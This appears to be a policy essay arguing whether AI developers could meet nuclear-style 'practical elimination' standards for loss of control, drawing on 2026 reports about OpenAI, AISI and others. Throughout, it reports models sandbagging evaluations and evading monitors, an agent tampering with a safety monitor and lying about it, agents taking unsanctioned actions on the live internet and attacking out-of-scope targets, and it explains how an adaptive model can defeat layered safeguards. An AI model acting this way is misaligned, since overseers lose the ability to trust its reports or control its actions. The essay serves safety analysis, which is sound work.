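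The case of a model in charge of security is plausible, because OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI has also described the slow sequence. It wrote in a September post that people might struggle to monitor or direct research that AI increasingly carried out, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

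IRSN argues for mitigating slow containment failures because operators have time to act. That argument is weaker for a slow loss of control over AI, since the people who would have to act may no longer understand what is happening.

The list would also be less complete than a nuclear one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. It drew on failures in earlier incidents when it evaluated GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. AISI called detecting failures that no earlier model had shown "an urgent and open technical question".

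### Claims that need no monitoring

For AI, the IAEA's conditions for physical impossibility would rule out relying on monitors, automatic shutdown or human approval. A developer could still argue that a model is too weak to cause the outcome, or that it has no connection through which it could do so.

In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguments from inability, using the example of a system without offensive cyber capabilities. For a program that only sorts photographs, such an argument is close to conclusive. For a general model, the developer has to infer inability from failed tests, which the model might have passed with better tools or more time. AISI has found that giving agents more computing power changes their measured capability. A model may also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without being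 detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

These claims also do not last long. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which customers had by then been using for about three months, had succeeded in every run it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so an inability claim based on Sol's results would have lapsed with the next generation.

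The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The result therefore does not show that they could break into any well-defended company. But a developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous ability cannot discount the result because safeguards and defenders were absent. It has to show that the model would fail even with no safeguards and nobody watching.

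Developers cannot reliably predict when a claim will lapse. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's models' scores on log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that one model began to solve long-standing mathematical problems after an upgrade brought its score to about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

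An inability claim can therefore cover a fixed model with a known set of tools, but not a training run, because the run produces a stronger model before anyone has tested it.

The argument from disconnection depends less on what the model can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's files take up 1 terabyte and the only cable out of the building can carry 1,000 bytes per second:

1,000,000,000,000 / 1,000 = 1 billion seconds, or about 32 years

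A complete copy of those files could not leave through that cable in less time, just as an 8-cubic-metre tank cannot deliver 10 cubic metres of water. But if the developer serves a million users at once and sends each 1,000 bytes per second, the same copy could leave in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The limit also does not stop harmful text or code, which takes up very little space. People read what a model writes and run the programs it produces, so any useful model has some connection to the world.

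OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It isolates them with sandboxes (restricted software environments), virtual machines and network barriers. Engineers have to configure all of these safeguards correctly, so in nuclear terms the safeguards resemble the large tank with a valve.

### What high confidence would demand

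Developers would have to make most of their case by showing with high confidence that each sequence of events leading to loss of control is extremely unlikely. Nuclear and aviation practice suggests what that would take.

**Independent layers.** OpenAI says it uses defence in depth and that the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxing alone is not enough. It relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment, meaning the model's own tendency to act as intended, once the model has wider access. A safety review must approve each move to the next stage. This resembles the nuclear approach, but OpenAI has not shown how independent the layers are.

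**Developers would have to ensure that no single failure leads to catastrophe.** On 28 July, AISI was testing seven models on simulated networks in what it expected to be a routine exercise. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking. It had not told them how they were allowed to use that access, which OpenAI notes as a possible contributing cause. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" in these circumstances. Little except the models' own restraint protected the public, and an engineer who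 had to rule out single failures would have rejected that arrangement.

**Limits on hidden faults.** METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. One could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

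Suppose a hidden fault appears in a monitor once a year on average and stays until the next inspection. The monitor would be out of action about 21 per cent of the time with inspections every six months, and about 1 per cent of the time with weekly inspections.

Engineers could assess the safety margin of the Flamanville vessel by comparing its toughness with the stress on it, but AI developers have no such ratio. The closest thing is the gap between a model's capabilities and those it would need to escape control. AISI stresses that its tests show only a model's minimum capabilities, so the true margin may be smaller than the measured one by an unknown amount.

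**Surveillance in service.** Since August, OpenAI has monitored all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent might therefore act for about an hour after a concern is detected. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took over five hours, so an hour looks short enough to stop that kind of attack, at least until a faster model arrives. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

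### Why misconduct rates are not catastrophe rates

AISI again switched off the filters for its September 2026 tests. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and the earlier GPT-5.5 never did.

OpenAI's own simulation, which used 54,218 tasks from the company's internal work, recorded 34 instances of more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra's rate was about one instance in 1,600 tasks. The rate AISI found is roughly 470 times higher, and its test ranks the two models in the opposite order. The two tests count different acts in different settings. AISI was looking for a particular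 failure, while most of OpenAI's tasks probably gave the models little reason to misbehave.

To get from misconduct to catastrophe, an analyst would need several more factors:

catastrophes per year = tasks per year × chance of an opportunity × chance that the model takes it × chance that all safeguards fail × chance that nobody can reverse the harm

Suppose that a model does 10 billion tasks a year and one in 100,000 offers an opportunity like the one in AISI's test. If the model makes an attempt in 29.2 per cent of those 100,000 tasks, it makes 29,200 attempts a year. If the safeguards miss one attempt in 1,000, about 29 get through, and if one in 10,000 of those is irreversible, there is one catastrophe about every 340 years. If both of these last two rates were ten times higher, there would be one about every three and a half years. Only the 29.2 per cent was measured, and it may not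 apply outside the simulation.

The direction of the error is also unclear. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have recognised the simulation. A model that suspects a test might behave better to make a good impression, or worse because nobody real would suffer. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its judgement. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of the attacks. But Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say exactly what was in scope.

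Low observed failure rates are also inconclusive. Even a perfect record in 54,218 tasks would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 18,000. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

These tests still show that an attempt is a realistic starting event, so a developer cannot leave the sequence off its list as too improbable.

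### A system that responds to its safeguards

Unlike the hot water in a reactor, a capable AI system that is pursuing a goal may notice the barriers around it and act on what it learns about them. Its efforts to get past them then become a common cause of failure that can defeat every layer of protection at once.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Three layers each fail in one run out of 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together in one run out of a million. Now suppose that in one run out of 1,000 the model is actively trying to get past the layers, and that each then fails half the time:

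1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8,000

The system fails at least 125 times as often as it would if its layers failed independently. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this, because each can still have an average failure rate of one in 100.

A valve that has opened in 1,000 tests will probably open in the next one, but the same record is weaker evidence that an AI model will behave well. The model may be well aligned, or it may also have recognised the tests. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when developers are evaluating them, and current methods of auditing alignment to become less effective.

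OpenAI's results for Astra support part of this concern. The company monitors a model partly by reading its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while it works. Astra controls this text better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI asked Astra to commit certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors. OpenAI points out that these findings come mostly from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol overall. But in October the company disclosed that an Astra agent had tampered with a safety monitor and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

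One reply is that security engineers have always dealt with opponents who adapt. They hire people to attack their own systems and repair the flaws the attackers find. OpenAI did this in September with teams of AI agents, which found previously unknown flaws. After repairs, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity", in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Such testing provides real evidence, which an untested design lacks. But the word "trivially" doesn't rule out routes that take effort, and a test by today's agents gives little evidence of what future agents could do.

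A developer can also use different kinds of layers, such as conventional software, a differently trained model and a human reviewer, which are unlikely to share every weakness. In the reactor example, a valve of a different design gave a hundredfold improvement. The gain is smaller if the AI system being guarded can study all three layers.

The most ambitious reply is that a well-aligned model would not try to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI calls alignment its primary lever, and on its own tests Astra was an improvement on Sol. But OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was more deceptive about its own actions and more inclined to go ahead without permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The tests caught the decline, but they also showed that good alignment in one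 version does not guarantee it in the next, so the developer has to make this part of the argument again for each version.

### Safety cases before training

A developer would make these arguments in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. In its early sketches of safety cases, Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, but wanted a checkable argument that would ideally bound the probability of catastrophe.

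On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new capabilities bring unplanned complexity.

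The fullest account of OpenAI's training safety guidelines is 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site. The safety case for a training run has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If a new problem undermines the case, the company has to start its plan for pausing every affected run.

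Some of the technical guidelines address the problem that a model may change its behavior in response to the checks on it. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, because a model that is penalized for revealing a bad plan may learn to hide its plans. Agents' records should go into storage that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

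Much of this matches nuclear practice, including the search for weaknesses, the written case and the duty to reopen it. The dissenting report goes beyond anything in the IAEA's guidance to designers. However, the plan lacks an outside authority that can refuse approval. The reviewers with a veto work for the company that wants the model, although auditors and an internal oversight body would have access to the documents. The blogger thezvi doubts the plan would be enough, but thinks full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

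A safety case is only a format, and a developer can use one to argue that whatever level of risk it chooses is "acceptable". Practical elimination would add a fixed outcome that the developer has to rule out and a standard of proof for showing that it has done so.

### Tolerating a known fault

AI developers do not know the risk per hour, so they cannot use it to calculate a repair deadline as aviation regulators do. In 2026, OpenAI decided case by case.

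| Date | What OpenAI did | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| August | Paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and smaller trial runs |
| September | Paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access | Attack tests by its own agents, and repairs |
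| September | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing; the company plans further training from the same base model |

These pauses are closer to a grounding than to temporary tolerance. OpenAI imposed them on itself, but it also decided when to resume. The Boeing 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months, until a regulator approved the repair. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, and three weeks later METR and Redwood still had not verified its fixes to the weaknesses they had found.

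A developer needs temporary tolerance less than an airline does, because it runs most copies of a closed model on its own computers and can replace them all within hours, whereas airlines need months to fit new parts. But going back to the previous model is not always safer. Sol received about twice as many serious flags as Astra in OpenAI's simulation, so going back from Astra to Sol might have increased some risks while reducing others.

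Practical elimination would be harder to show for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall them. Nuclear regulators expect safeguards to stay in place, but a developer that publishes its model cannot promise this, since users can remove them. Its safety case would have to rest almost entirely on the model being unable to cause a loss of control. AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

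A rule for deployed models could work without a risk figure. The developer would have to show that an interim measure reduces the danger, have an outsider verify this, and withdraw the model if the permanent repair missed a date set in advance. The rule would let a developer keep running a model with minor faults, but not one with a fault in the monitoring meant to reveal the next fault.

### A halt, or the right price

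Critics can fairly say that requiring practical elimination would stop the development of the most capable systems, because nobody can yet show with high confidence that a model able to defeat its own monitors will not do so. The nuclear rule came after research had made its goal look achievable, but AI developers would face the requirement before they had methods to meet it.

Some people accept that conclusion. *AI #197*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence without a good plan even for an aligned one. OpenAI uses similar language in *People must remain in control of the future*, which states that the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this ranks control above every benefit. It does not specify what evidence would show that control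 was safe, which is the part a regulator would have to enforce.

Altman describes the sacrifices as worthwhile. He distinguishes pacing from stopping and says that no competitive pressure should justify letting capabilities get ahead of alignment and monitoring. The sacrifices so far include the delayed training runs, the extra computing for monitoring and the pausing of a quarter of OpenAI's production engineering projects for security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. These sacrifices are large, but the company still released GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year. They were also made to meet a much weaker standard than practical elimination.

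The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the standard would restrict different systems at different points. A developer of a narrow model could meet it by arguing that the model is incapable of causing a loss of control. A developer of a more capable agent might meet it by showing that people could stop the agent and repair the damage. The standard would require a halt only for systems that could cause irreversible harm and whose developers have no more independent barriers to add. Companies have already accepted halts in principle. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies with conditions for stopping development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model at its "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

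A stronger objection is that one developer's halt does not reduce the danger if its rivals carry on. OpenAI complains that it paused in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Pachocki has proposed shared limits that developers would not cross until they had better ways to monitor AI, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. The Vanguard USA found no other developer agreeing to them. A reactor designer that cannot make its safety case loses the contract, and so does any competitor with the same flaw, because the same regulator judges them all. Without a common regulator, the most careful AI developer would fall behind its rivals while the public was only partly protected.
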